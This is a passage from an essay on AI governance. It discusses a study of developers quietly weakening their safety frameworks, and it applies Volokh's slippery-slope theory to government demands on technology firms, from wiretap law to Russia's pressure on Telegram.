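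In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens by tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Of the changes he traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. On a strict standard, developers' own accounts of the revisions omitted 64 percent of the material changes or described them too vaguely to identify. On a lenient standard, the figure was 30 percent. Developers failed to disclose 70 percent of weakenings on the strict standard, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

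An AI system did most of the initial coding, and Zhu, who designed the categories, settled disputed cases. Another person might therefore get somewhat different numbers. His rates also leave out most of Anthropic's recent revisions because Anthropic publishes a marked-up text showing every change.

Controls that governments wanted often grew, while promises that companies made to themselves mostly shrank. This is probably because police forces and security agencies keep asking for more access, and few people with comparable power ask developers to keep their own testing rules strict. Zhu gives legislators good reason to prefer a statute to another pledge.

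### From voters to security agencies

The research on self-regulation concerns people who must spend a lot of money or effort to act politically, unlike a security agency that already has a legal power it can use. In the example above, firms could buy off voters with 22 because a campaign cost 10. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took the Commerce Department a few hours' work. When officials can act with almost no effort, the model implies that a company must concede almost everything to leave them no reason to act.

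Partial concessions also satisfy voters better than they satisfy investigators. Cutting pollution in half helps the people who breathe it, but an officer with a warrant for one person's messages gets nothing from a system that can read only other people's. Companies can do more or less threat monitoring and pre-release testing, so they have more room to bargain over those than over access to messages.

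The cases also differ in how easily companies can tell what concessions would be enough. An industry can read polls and bills to learn what voters want, but in 2026 AI developers faced classified tests, an unpublished framework and, in Anthropic's account, a phone call that mentioned a national security threat without details. A company that offers a concession in those conditions has to guess whether it will satisfy the government.

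Malhotra and colleagues did find that officials, as well as voters and activists, responded to voluntary programmes. But the questions concerned environmental regulation, and officials who regulate pollution don't want to use it, while intelligence agencies want the access for their own work. A voluntary scheme may convince an environmental regulator that a law would be wasted effort, but it shows an intelligence agency that the access is feasible.

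If this reasoning is right, accommodation should work better with legislatures than with agencies that can already act. The cases in the table fit this pattern only loosely. The 1994 negotiators got a narrower law from Congress, and after OpenAI gave way, Canada's bill was milder than its ministers had threatened. Companies that accommodated the agencies enforcing China's and Russia's rules got much less. But Lotus got a lasting concession from an agency with full power over its exports, and OpenAI was able to go ahead with its launch. In both cases the officials also wanted the product to succeed, because Lotus and OpenAI were American companies with foreign rivals.

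### How one step lowers the cost of the next

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how the ratchet can work without anyone changing their mind. He imagines a plan to put video cameras on street lamps, with no face recognition and with tapes that the police reuse every day. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want only this limited version, and 60 percent would also like face recognition and permanent storage. But 30 percent of the people who like cameras in principle think they cost too much.

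At first, the full system would fail with 42 percent of the vote (70 percent of 60 percent), while the limited system passes with 56 percent. Once the limited system's cameras are installed and paid for, the objection about cost disappears, and the full system passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the outcome they liked least.

Volokh suggests asking whether a measure would give the government information, tools, experience or legal power that makes a later measure easier. Legal power is the clearest link in the table. The 1994 wiretap law let the Justice Department get the law extended to broadband through a regulator instead of Congress. Filtering equipment gave Russian officials a tool, which they used on Twitter in 2021 and on Telegram in 2026.

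Volokh's main example is the information in a register of gun owners, which would show police where to search if the state later banned guns. Russia's register of messaging services worked similarly, as the FSB demanded Telegram's encryption keys two weeks after the regulator added Telegram to the register. The parallel is imperfect because a single law had created both the register and the duty to hand over keys.

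Experience with voluntary controls is a weaker link to compulsory ones, because showing that a control is practical doesn't guarantee support for requiring it. Facebook's voluntary scanning helped the European Commission argue that compulsory scanning was practical, but member governments still would not agree to it.

The cases differ in what followed a failure. Volokh expects a failed first step to make people more sceptical of a bigger one, and the failures of Clipper and key recovery did leave American officials with little appetite for a mandate. But Russia followed its failed 2018 block of Telegram with a more powerful system. Volokh describes a separate mechanism for this, in which some people would rather have no ban but cannot stand one that everyone ignores, so they support harsher enforcement once the ban exists. That describes a regulator humiliated by Telegram fairly well, though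 Russia had other reasons to want the new system.

How easy a control is to impose also doesn't explain when governments demand it. OpenAI could have lowered its reporting threshold at any time, but the political pressure to do so came after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. China's censorship demands grew for domestic companies too, regardless of what Apple or LinkedIn had built. Ease seems to determine how far officials go once something else has made them want to act.

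Volokh's argument applies more strongly to companies than to his voters, because voters get to vote on the second proposal, while a company that builds the first control may have no say in the next. Fear of the next control can lead a company to refuse one that would be harmless on its own, a result Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. His remedy is a binding limit on the later step. He argues that people who fear a total gun ban could accept registration more easily if a constitution protected gun ownership.

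The 1994 wiretap law has a limit of this kind. It doesn't require carriers to decrypt messages when they don't hold the keys, and that clause has survived every attempt to widen the law. Nothing similar protects a developer that lets officials test a model before release. In his letter of 30 June 2026, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls without specifying what would justify doing so. Developers could agree to early testing much more safely if a statute barred officials from restricting a model based on the developer's own disclosures unless a court had heard the developer first.
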